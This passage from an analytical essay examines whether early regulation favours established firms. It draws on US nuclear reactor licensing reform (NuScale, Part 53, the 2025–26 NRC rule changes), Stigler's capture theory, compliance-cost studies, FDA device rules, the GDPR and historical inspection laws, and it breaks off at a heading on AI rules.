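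Both parts assume a reactor full of hot water at high pressure. Regulators worried most that a pipe in such a plant would break, causing the water to flash to steam and the fuel to lose its cooling. The section on what a permit application must contain refers in detail to such accidents and to the containment building, and most of it has not changed since 1968, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A reactor cooled by molten salt runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so a leak would not boil its coolant away. Some designers also rely on tough coatings around the fuel, rather than a heavy building, to hold in radioactive material. Other rules contain figures meant for large light-water plants, such as the amount an owner must set aside for dismantling.

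The core design criteria, which date from 1971, explicitly apply only to water-cooled plants. The British Act of 1865 was too broad, and narrower wording would have exempted Parkyns's tricycle, but narrow criteria don't exempt a reactor builder from approval, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. The builder of a molten-salt reactor therefore still needs approval but has no agreed list of requirements to meet.

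A designer can ask for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for the new plant, arguing for each one separately. The designer must also prove that the safety features work. For light-water reactors, decades of operating records already provide much of the proof. For newer designs, NRC rules allow the designer either to combine analysis with tests and operating experience or to test a prototype.

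Applicants pay for the review by the hour, because Congress has required the NRC since 1990 to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The rate reached $318 an hour in 2025. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2015 that certifying a design cost $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees, out of the $1 billion to $2 billion needed to develop and certify it. Fees of $50 million add $50 per kilowatt to the cost of a single 1,000-megawatt plant. They would add about $33,000 per kilowatt to a single 1.5-megawatt reactor, though a company that sold many copies could spread the fees across them.

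### NuScale's approval and its lost customer

NuScale, an Oregon company, holds the first NRC certification for a small modular reactor, a type built in a factory and installed in groups. The reactor uses light water, like older plants, so the rules should have suited it better than most new designs, yet NuScale needed more than a dozen exemptions. One concerned control-room staffing, because the NRC's table of required operators had no entry for twelve reactors run from one room. Another concerned the electrical supplies that older plants need for their cooling pumps, because NuScale's reactor cools itself by natural circulation.

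NuScale began talking to the NRC in 2008 and filed its application, about 12,000 pages long, at the end of 2016. The staff accepted it in March 2017 and finished the safety evaluation in August 2020. The NRC then took until January 2023 to issue the certification as a formal rule. NuScale says the application required more than $500 million and two million hours of labour, and that it gave reviewers access to two million pages of supporting documents.

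NuScale says the NRC's staff spent about 115,000 hours on the first phase of the review. Those hours cost roughly $31 million at the rates of the time. Even if the later phases together took as many hours, the fees came to only about an eighth of the $500 million. Most of the rest paid for engineering, testing and documents. It is unclear how much of that work the rules added, since any careful buyer would also have wanted proof that the reactor was safe.

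Before the certification was complete, NuScale had raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts, which required a new approval. The NRC accepted the new application for review in July 2023 and approved the design 22 months later, in May 2025. The first safety review had taken 41 months. The rules had barely changed, so the time saved must have come mainly from the similarity of the two designs and from what NuScale and the NRC had learned.

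NuScale had lost its first customer by then. A Utah-based group of municipal utilities had planned to build six of the larger reactors in Idaho. In January 2023 the project's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The $89 price already included a federal subsidy of about $30 per megawatt-hour. The sponsors blamed higher interest rates and the price of steel and other materials. Towns had signed up for only about a quarter of the power, and the partners cancelled the project that November.

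The cost of licensing can't explain the cancellation. Charging NuScale's entire $500 million licensing cost to this one 462-megawatt plant would have added about $1,100 per kilowatt, but the project's estimated total cost had risen by about $8,700 per kilowatt, to roughly $20,000. Licensing may have contributed indirectly, since earlier approval might have let the utilities buy steel before prices jumped. Safety requirements also affected the design, and nobody has published a figure for how much they added to the cost.

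### A permit for Kairos and a refusal for Oklo

The old rules left some room for other coolants. Regulators licensed Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, under Part 50 in 1973. Kairos Power applied in autumn 2021 to build Hermes, a reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten fluoride salt, and received a construction permit in December 2023. Kairos had asked the NRC to review important documents in advance, including the criteria Kairos proposed to use in place of the light-water design criteria. The NRC had published guidance in 2018 on adapting the light-water criteria to other coolants.

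Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 to build and run a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho that would use sealed pipes of liquid metal to carry heat away from the fuel. In January 2022 the NRC refused the application without ruling on whether the design was safe, and left Oklo free to apply again. It said Oklo had repeatedly failed to supply enough information about possible accidents and about which components were important to safety.

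The comparison is a little unfair to Oklo. Hermes is a test reactor that will generate no electricity, and Kairos asked only for permission to build it, which requires a preliminary design under Part 50. Oklo asked for permission to build and operate its reactor under Part 52, which requires a nearly complete design. But any safety regulator would need to know what accidents were possible, whatever the coolant, so the refusal is weak evidence of lock-in. NuScale's exemptions are better evidence. A commercial plant has also made quick progress under the old rules. The NRC's staff finished its safety review of TerraPower's 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application.

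### Seven years to write Part 53

Congress first ordered a general remedy in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019 and gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. The staff's 2022 draft ran to more than a thousand pages, and developers complained that it would be harder to use than the old rules. In 2024 the commissioners told the staff to simplify it. The NRC issued the final version, Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year early (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Nuclear News, 2026). It took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC notice.

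Part 53 sets safety goals and relies less on lists of required equipment. The designer estimates how often each chain of failures might occur and how much radiation it would release. Those estimates help determine which equipment needs the strictest treatment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect this approach to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps to halve the cost of an application.

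These are still forecasts. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the NRC had received no applications under Part 53 as of November 2026. Seven months is a short time, and companies that have already prepared documents for Parts 50 and 52 have good reason to finish under those rules. They can do so because Part 53 is optional (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). If the new rules turn out badly, applicants can go back to the old ones, so the NRC risked little by trying them.

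The second law, the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, dealt with fees and procedure. Since October 2025, companies applying to license advanced reactors have paid $148 an hour, less than half the normal rate. The difference between the two rates would come to about $20 million over the 115,000 hours of NuScale's first phase. The Act also led to an April 2026 rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which loosened the procedure for hearings the NRC must hold even when nobody opposes a plant.

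### What changed under Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. By April 2026 the NRC had 28 rules planned or under way in response, and its staff expected the final versions in November, according to the American Institute of Physics. In September the chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). When the deadline for revising the regulations passed in late November, most of the largest changes were still proposals.

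| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, for any type of reactor | Final, in force since 29 April |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, published 15 April |
| Designs already tested by the energy or defence department | Final, issued in October |
| Narrower reviews by the expert safety committee | Published 17 November, due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Part 57, for very small reactors | Proposed 1 May |
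| Radiation protection | Proposed 15 July |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed 16 July |
| Earthquake design, backfits and reporting | Proposed in September |

The NRC also finished two rules on environmental reviews in the spring (Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulator Finalizes Review Rule for New Reactors* (2026)).

The July licensing proposal would do the most to remove light-water assumptions from Parts 50 and 52. It contains 17 sets of changes in about 550 pages, and officials say it could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion (*A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). Designers could propose alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose without asking for an exemption. The NRC would also replace some wording about water-cooled plants and let a renewed operating licence run for 40 years instead of 20.

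Some of the changes concern the backfits that made reactors so expensive in the 1970s. Trump's order called for raising the threshold for the NRC to require design changes during construction. The proposal makes a modest change in that direction. According to Power Magazine, the NRC could no longer order changes to a certified design simply to make plants more alike, but it could still order them for safety. The NRC would also let builders depart from a certified design more easily, having found that some of the change requests at the Vogtle plant in Georgia may have had no importance for safety. This should reduce delays at a single site. But EDF kept French costs steady by refusing its own engineers' changes within a series, and a rule that makes changes easier could leave every American plant slightly different again.

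Another part of the proposal would let developers start building permanent parts of a plant before they have a construction permit, as long as those parts don't affect safety. Justice Douglas objected to the Detroit permit on the grounds that a company is hard to refuse once it has spent millions. His objection applies here too, though a developer would be risking its own money.

According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the September proposal would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants and remove the expiry date from standard design approvals. Manufacturers would no longer have to pay for renewals, but a design could remain approved after the knowledge reviewers relied on had become outdated.

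### Borrowing another department's tests

The October rule addresses the shortage of evidence about new designs. If the Department of Energy or the defence department (renamed the Department of War by Trump) has authorised and tested a reactor, a company can use the results in its application for a commercial licence. The company must explain how the results meet NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finished under the order.

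This should help most with unfamiliar coolants, for which each company would otherwise have to produce its own data. Light water reactors got started in a similar way, using experience from government reactors. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, and Trump's order says the NRC should look only at new risks, without revisiting what the other departments have settled. If the NRC followed that strictly, an agency that wants reactors built would again be making some of the safety judgements, which is the conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the AEC. Under the final rule, which is more cautious than the order, the applicant still has to meet every legal requirement and the NRC still evaluates the commercial plant independently.

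### A smaller role for the safety committee

The November rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which warned about the Detroit breeder in 1956. The committee will focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other questions important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC issued the rule as a direct final rule, which means it will take effect automatically unless the public submits significant adverse comments by 17 December.

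Gayed reports that the committee will no longer have to review licence renewals. The NRC expects 85 renewals and estimates that the change will save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel on each. At the hourly cost implied by the agency's other estimates, the saving is about $42,000 per renewal. That is a trivial sum for a power station, but Gayed argues that the reviews also add months of delay.

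A bigger change is that the committee will need the commissioners' approval to start general studies of its own. Its most useful warnings have often been about problems others had missed. In 2020, it pointed out that water low in boron, an element that absorbs neutrons, might collect inside NuScale's reactor during an accident and later flow into the core, where it could restart the chain reaction. NuScale then changed the design. Under the new rule, the committee would still review a first-of-a-kind reactor like that one, but it would have less freedom to investigate a danger common to many plants if the commissioners did not want it to.

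### The dispute over radiation and independence

The radiation proposal has drawn the most public criticism. It would delete ALARA, the principle that doses must be as low as reasonably achievable. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the legal dose limits would stay the same. In place of ALARA, plants would have to take set precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal the most significant revision of these standards since 1991.

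Nieh argues that designers of new reactors need more predictability. They have to decide how much shielding to install, but "reasonable" means different things to different people, so they can't be sure how much will be enough. Existing plants already have procedures and should see little change. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says companies will keep reducing doses anyway. Work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, which gives them a practical reason to do so.

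In ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that parts of the NRC's proposed rule, such as the standards for radioactive releases, would permit higher doses in some cases even with the overall cap unchanged. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) confirms that the proposal includes higher dose limits for releases, so the statement that the limits are not changing is true only of the main ones. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people who live near nuclear sites could receive more radiation than they do now.

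Suppose 10,000 neighbours of a plant each received an extra 0.01 rem a year, a tenth of the yearly limit for members of the public. At one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, the extra radiation would cause roughly one death every 20 years. If very small doses do no harm, as many supporters of the change believe, it would cause none. The proposal leaves that disagreement open. It keeps the assumption that risk is proportional to dose but applies it more narrowly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The ALARA principle probably explains little of what reactors cost to build, so removing it is unlikely to make them much cheaper.

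Critics also question the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, wrote in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly because it must now submit its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that the agency still makes its own decisions and will not approve an unsafe reactor, whatever the timetable. Judi Greenwald, in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, welcomes many of the changes but wants the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and what its staff sends them. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the staff's engineers agreed with a rule.

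Officials can also loosen rules before they understand a technology. Light-water plants have operated for thousands of reactor-years, while most of the new designs have never operated. A limited relaxation that the NRC can reverse, such as an optional set of rules, is easier to defend than a permanent one.

### How long the mismatch lasted

The NRC's predecessor wrote much of the section on permit applications in 1968, 58 years before Part 53 took effect. By comparison, Britain's red flag rule for road locomotives lasted thirteen years. The 58-year figure exaggerates the harm, because for most of that time hardly anyone wanted to build another type of reactor. But the NRC published its first policy on advanced reactors in 1986, so it had known for about 40 years that other designs would need different treatment. Once Congress ordered new rules, they took seven years.

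The rules were not premature when written, because utilities were ordering dozens of large light-water plants and needed standards at once. Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that regulators in those years knew less about the technology and lacked today's tools for analysing safety. Waiting for those tools would have meant decades without standards. The failure was that nobody revised the rules later, for the same reason Foreman-Peck suggested for British road law. Companies that might have asked for a change did not yet exist, and existing companies had plants that suited the old wording.

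Exemptions eased the mismatch between old rules and new designs but did not end it. Nieh calls them "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear". Each one applies to a single design or plant, so the next applicant has to make the case again and pay for the review. Exemptions also weaken the pressure for reform, because a company that has won one no longer needs the rule to change. The NRC could have treated repeated requests as a sign that a rule needed changing. If it had to propose an amendment whenever several applicants needed the same exemption, changes to rules such as the one on control-room staffing would not have to wait for a general overhaul.

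Small rules would probably have helped more. The NRC proposed the rule on tested designs on 2 April 2026 and finished it in October. The July package combines the deletion of an obsolete footnote about a 1974 electrical standard with a proposal to allow some reactors in more populated areas. Nobody is likely to oppose deleting the footnote, but that change now has to wait for a decision on the proposal, much as the red flag stayed in the statute while Parliament argued over larger reforms. Part 53 was too big a job for a quick rule, but the NRC could have corrected individual rules that assumed a light-water reactor at any time since the 1980s.

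Expiry dates are harder to judge. Under a rule that took effect in January 2026, several NRC regulations will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends them, and some future ones will last no more than five years at a time (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*). The executive order behind it exempts permitting systems that Congress has authorised, so it does not cover the main licensing rules. If those rules had carried expiry dates from the start, the NRC would have had to reconsider them regularly, but it would probably have renewed them unchanged in 1980 or 1990, when no company was asking to build a different type of reactor.

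Letting the licensing criteria expire would have been worse, because builders would still have needed a licence but would no longer have known how to get one, whereas drivers may simply go faster when a speed limit expires. American reactors have also usually taken more than five years to build, so if the criteria expired after five years, a company could start work under one set of rules and finish under another, as many did in the 1970s. A scheduled review, with the old rule staying in force until a new one replaces it, would avoid that risk.

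## Whether early rules favour established firms

The old American licensing rules burden companies developing new types of reactor more than the owners of existing plants, who already have their licences. This pattern fits the claim by critics of early regulation that rules protect established firms. Economists have tested that claim, but mostly in industries other than cars and nuclear power.

### Why an industry might want rules

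The idea of regulatory capture is usually traced to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

Stigler argued that American oil companies sought limits on imports instead of cash because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share of it. The limits cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let anyone start a major new airline since Congress created it in 1938. In trucking, more than 5,000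 applicants a year sought federal licences while the number of licensed carriers fell.

Stigler's main statistical test concerns an incumbent technology, the railway. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the states, Stigler found that limits were higher where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for a four-wheel truck. Limits were also higher where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good.

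These three factors explain about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Freight also travels further in large, empty states, which might have allowed heavier trucks anyway. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain without the railways' influence. They are a clearer example of road rules protecting an older form of transport than the red flag requirement is.

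The first weakness ProMarket lists in the article is that the words "as a rule" claim too much. Stigler's evidence also shows that the largest firms don't always benefit most. The oil quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than their sales would give them in a market.

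Sam Peltzman, the critic of car safety standards, later defended a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large companies can far more easily afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove out many small banks. On this view, a rule can benefit established firms even if they never asked for it.

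### A fixed cost for a large firm and a small one

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a firm might support a rule that costs it money. A firm that tries to ruin its competitors by cutting prices loses money until they give up. If it can raise their costs instead, they have to charge more or sell less, and it gains immediately. Its own costs may rise too, but it still profits if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit. They called this "raising rivals' costs". One of their examples was an industry-wide wage agreement, which raises costs more for firms that rely on labour than for firms that rely on machines.

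Suppose every firm in an industry sells its product for $100 and spends $80 making each unit. A new rule requires each firm to run a compliance office that costs $1 million a year, however much the firm sells. A large firm that sells a million units a year pays $1 a unit, and its profit falls from $20 million to $19 million. A small firm that sells 20,000 units a year pays $50 a unit. Its profit of $400,000 becomes a loss of $600,000, and the firm closes.

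Even if the large firm picks up all the small firm's customers, it earns only another $400,000, which is less than the $1 million the rule costs it. To profit from the rule, it must take over the customers of three such firms or raise its price by more than $1 without losing sales. A large firm in an industry with few small competitors therefore has little reason to want the rule.

The result also depends on how lawmakers structure the cost. The table shows each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, if prices and sales stay the same.

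| | Small firm (20,000 units) | Medium firm (60,000 units) | Large firm (1,000,000 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.40 | 1.20 | 20 |
| $1 million for every firm | −0.60 | 0.20 | 19 |
| $1 million, but firms selling under 50,000 units are exempt | 0.40 | 0.20 | 19 |
| $1 for each unit sold | 0.38 | 1.14 | 19 |

An exemption saves the small firm but discourages it from growing. A firm that sells just under 50,000 units earns almost $1 million a year. Once it passes the threshold, it has to sell 100,000 units to earn that much again. A cost of $1 a unit takes 5 percent of every firm's profit, so it doesn't favour any of them.

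### What American firms spend on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, have the broadest evidence on firm size. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to government rules. They applied the scores to a federal survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was 1.34 percent on a narrow definition and 3.33 percent on a broad one that includes tax work.

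Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share, about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. As in the worked example with an exemption, the burden was heaviest for mid-sized firms. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the low costs of small firms partly to exemptions, and they found no evidence that differences in enforcement explain the pattern. Above 500 employees, the share falls because large firms can hire specialists who handle compliance for the whole company.

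This counts against the idea that rules usually burden the smallest firms most, at least among firms already operating. It is much weaker evidence about firms that never opened. The study leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which a newcomer has to pay before it earns anything. It also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, on whom small firms probably rely more. Trebbi and colleagues cite earlier research on entry, including a study that found air-quality rules greatly reduced the number of new plants in New York State in the 1980s.

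### Medical devices

Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted medical devices into three risk classes. It usually requires clinical evidence before approving a device in the strictest class. Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School, studied what happened to the first company to bring each new type of high-risk device to market. Her data covered 847 approvals of 249 device types between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

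Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new type of medical device waited 34 percent (7.2 months) longer for approval than those that followed. The delay cost it at least 7 percent of what it spends to bring such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for the first firm. Small firms were less likely to go first. The Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that firms short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among the pioneers than among the followers.

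The delay favours large firms only indirectly. A large company also has to wait if it goes first, but it can bear the wait more easily than a small one, or let another company go first.

Stern attributes the delay mainly to uncertainty at the FDA and the companies about what evidence an application should contain, rather than to the novelty of the technology. Once the FDA published guidelines for nine types of device, later approvals took about 40 percent less time. This is a problem for critics of early rules, because clearer rules at an earlier date would have helped the pioneers. However, the FDA may have needed to review the first devices before it could write good guidelines, so some of the delay was probably unavoidable.

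*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares established types of medical device that the FDA moved to a less strict class with similar types that it left alone. In 12 cases the FDA, on its own initiative, moved a type from the strictest class to the middle one. Before the change, about one company new to the FDA submitted a device of a given type every ten years. Afterwards, about seven did. Firms with the least experience of the approval process increased their submissions by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent.

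The FDA also moved lower-risk devices from the middle regulatory class to the lightest, which requires little more than registration. Patent records suggest that 72 percent more new firms entered these markets. The estimated fall in the price of medical procedures using the devices was 32 percent when an AI model matched devices to procedures, and about 13 percent when human coders did. These results are good evidence that the old rules had kept small newcomers out.

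These results don't show that the FDA should have had lighter rules from the start, because Rogers found that the effect on safety depended on how long a type of device had existed. After the FDA relaxed the rules, serious incidents tended to become a larger share of all reported problems for young devices and a smaller share for old ones. The turning point was about 30 years for devices leaving the strictest class and 63 for those leaving the middle class. Both ages are rough, because few high-risk devices changed class and the FDA chose devices it already considered fairly safe. But more than 80 percent of the device types still in the strictest class are over 30 years old. The FDA took almost a decade to reclassify one kind of contact lens, largely because the change depended on data that the manufacturers owned.

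Strict testing can also help new firms, which have no reputation to reassure buyers and so may need an official test more than established firms do. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compare American medical device rules with Europe's looser ones. They estimate that without the information from required tests, the risk of a bad device would put off so many buyers that the market would shut down. They also estimate that American rules were close to the best balance between safety and access, and that more testing would have increased the benefits of the European market by 20 percent.

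### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect, over a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent.

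Many of the missing apps would have failed anyway, but the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

The law applied to every app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so the study has no unaffected apps for comparison. Any other change in Google's store in those months would look like an effect of the law. A survey of 650 German developers gives the finding some support, since one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates the effect. Large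 developers with successful apps faced fewer new competitors, but this evidence doesn't show that large developers gained.

The evidence on market shares is more direct. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues' 2022 working paper reports that three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely.

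By the end of 2018 websites were using as many suppliers as before, and overall concentration had returned to its old level, but concentration in advertising was still 6.3 percent higher. Regulators issued few fines that year, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that few were being punished. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last longer.

Apart from fixed compliance costs, Google and Facebook may have gained because a website that shares visitors' data with a careless supplier can get into trouble itself, so it may prefer a well-known company. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most suppliers lost it. Small firms that buy advertising can lose too. University of Colorado Boulder's *How privacy rules meant to protect consumers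 may hurt small businesses* (2025) gives the example of a brewer of non-alcoholic beer that grew by finding its customers through personalised advertisements.

Estimates of the effect on profits are less consistent. A working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), estimated that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by 8 percent on average and those of small technology firms by almost twice as much, while large technology firms were hardly affected. The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), estimated a fall of only 2.1 percent for technology firms. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence that the law hurt small firms more than large ones.

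At least one study, Yang (2025), *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found instead that the law reduced concentration among social media companies. The effect was stronger on large companies, but it had almost vanished after 2020. The economist Garrett Johnson, quoted in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, reviewed the research and concluded that studies had "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms. CNIL (2025), the French regulator that enforces the law, argues that nobody can yet estimate its effect on the whole economy. CNIL has an interest in that conclusion, but studies of apps and advertising suppliers do leave out most of the economy.

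### The meatpackers and the inspection law of 1906

Historians who think large companies sought regulation often cite the American Meat Inspection Act of 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and Congress responded by putting federal inspectors in them. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, recounts that the largest packers at first opposed the law but came to support it as a way to win back customers' trust, as long as taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Lindsey follows the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued in 1963 that the law favoured large firms by standardising costs and driving smaller competitors out of the market.

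The opposing account gives more weight to public anger and to the packers' fight against Senator Albert Beveridge's original bill. That bill would have charged packers a fee for each animal and required dates on cans, and the packers got both provisions removed. On this account, the packers accepted the law because they could not stop it, and they reduced what it would cost them.

The terms of the Act fit Kolko's view only partly. Public funding for inspectors spared both small and large plants a cost, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. The Act also covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so a local slaughterhouse could avoid it by selling within its own state. A small packer that wanted to sell nationally still had to pay for a cleaner plant, which may have kept some out. To settle the question, historians would need to know how many small packers closed because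 of the Act, rather than what the large packers said about it.

An earlier inspection law is a better example of a rule against a new technology. In the 1880s refrigerated railway cars let Chicago packers sell fresh beef in distant cities, where it undercut local butchers. In 1889 Minnesota banned the sale of fresh meat unless an official had inspected the live animal within the state during the 24 hours before slaughter. Beef slaughtered in Chicago could not meet that condition. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1890. Here the rule protected small firms that used an older method from large firms that used a new one.

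### Who gained from the rules on cars and reactors?

The histories of cars and reactors contain several kinds of rule, with different winners and losers.

| Rule | What the technology could do then | Form of the rule | Years to revision | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British road law, 1865 | Heavy engines hauled loads slowly, while light ones could go faster | Low speed limits, crew of three, red flag | 13 for the flag, 31 for light vehicles | Engine owners facing daytime bans; perhaps horses, railways and foreign car makers | Makers and users of light vehicles |
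| American state speed limits, from 1901 | Cars could exceed the limits | Limits that states could easily raise | A few | Horse users, briefly | Motorists, slightly |
| American pedestrian ordinances, 1920s | Cars were fast and common | Limits on where people could cross | Nearly 100 | Motorists and car makers | Pedestrians |
| Federal car standards, from 1968 | Makers already knew how to build most of the equipment | Safety standards for all new cars | About 1 for the seat-belt interlock | People in cars | Makers and buyers who paid for the equipment |
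| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | No reactor could compete with coal | Ban on private ownership | 8 | No company | Companies that wanted to build reactors, slightly |
| Backfit rule, 1970 | Small reactors had run for years, large ones hardly at all | Changes during construction, with no cost test | 18 | Coal | Reactor builders, utilities and their customers |
| Light-water licensing rules, 1968–71 | Utilities were ordering dozens of light-water reactors | Detailed requirements for one type of coolant | 55 to 58 | Light-water designs | Designers of other reactors |

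The British law of 1865 can't have protected established car makers, because Britain had none. It may have helped horse-drawn transport and the railways, but the railways had beaten the steam carriage long before. The French car makers who later sold to Britain had no part in the law. The engine makers who lobbied for it fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit more closely, but they wanted to escape the daytime bans and gained no protection from new competitors.

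American reactor builders fit the theory even less well. After 1970 the rules helped make reactors so expensive that orders stopped, while coal and gas plants kept their markets. If the builders had captured their regulator, they gained little from it. Congress had helped them more in 1957 by limiting their liability for accidents. But that protection was open to any company that later got a licence, and Stigler thought industries would avoid benefits they had to share with newcomers.

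The claim that early rules favour established firms is best supported by the position of companies designing new types of reactor, because a licence costs them about as much for a small plant as for a large one. It is harder to say which established firms gained. The rules favoured the established technology, large light-water reactors, but did little for its makers, who sold almost none in the United States for decades and so had few sales to protect.

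### Earliness, fixed cost or lack of revision

A fixed cost can favour large firms whatever the age of the technology. Google gained from Europe's data-protection law, which took effect when the web had been in commercial use for more than twenty years. A very early rule may be less likely to protect established firms, because a new industry often has none. But it can still favour wealthy companies that enter from other industries, as General Electric and Westinghouse did with reactors.

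Early rules do harm when lawmakers specify a detail that later turns out to be wrong. But the medical-device studies suggest that a lack of clear rules also hurts the first firms, and that strict testing is most useful while a device is young. An early rule can also be too weak. Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, in a law that Lindsey describes as too vague. It added stricter construction standards in 1852 and a central inspection service in 1871. Between those two reforms, an inspection system run by local officials let the *Sultana* sail with a badly repaired boiler, which exploded and killed about 1,700 people.

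The strongest evidence is against leaving early rules unrevised. In Rogers' study, the FDA had regulated two groups of devices in the same way, and newcomers arrived in large numbers only where it relaxed the rules. Most of the harm that the reactor rules and the British road law did to new designs came years after lawmakers wrote them.

Fixed costs and lack of revision also make each other worse. The small firm in the worked example loses $600,000 a year under the rule and would earn $400,000 a year without it. If investors expect lawmakers to remove the rule after two years, they can cover the $1.2 million in losses and earn the money back over the next three years. If they expect the rule to stay, they will close the firm at once or never start it.

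## How these histories are used in the debate over AI rules

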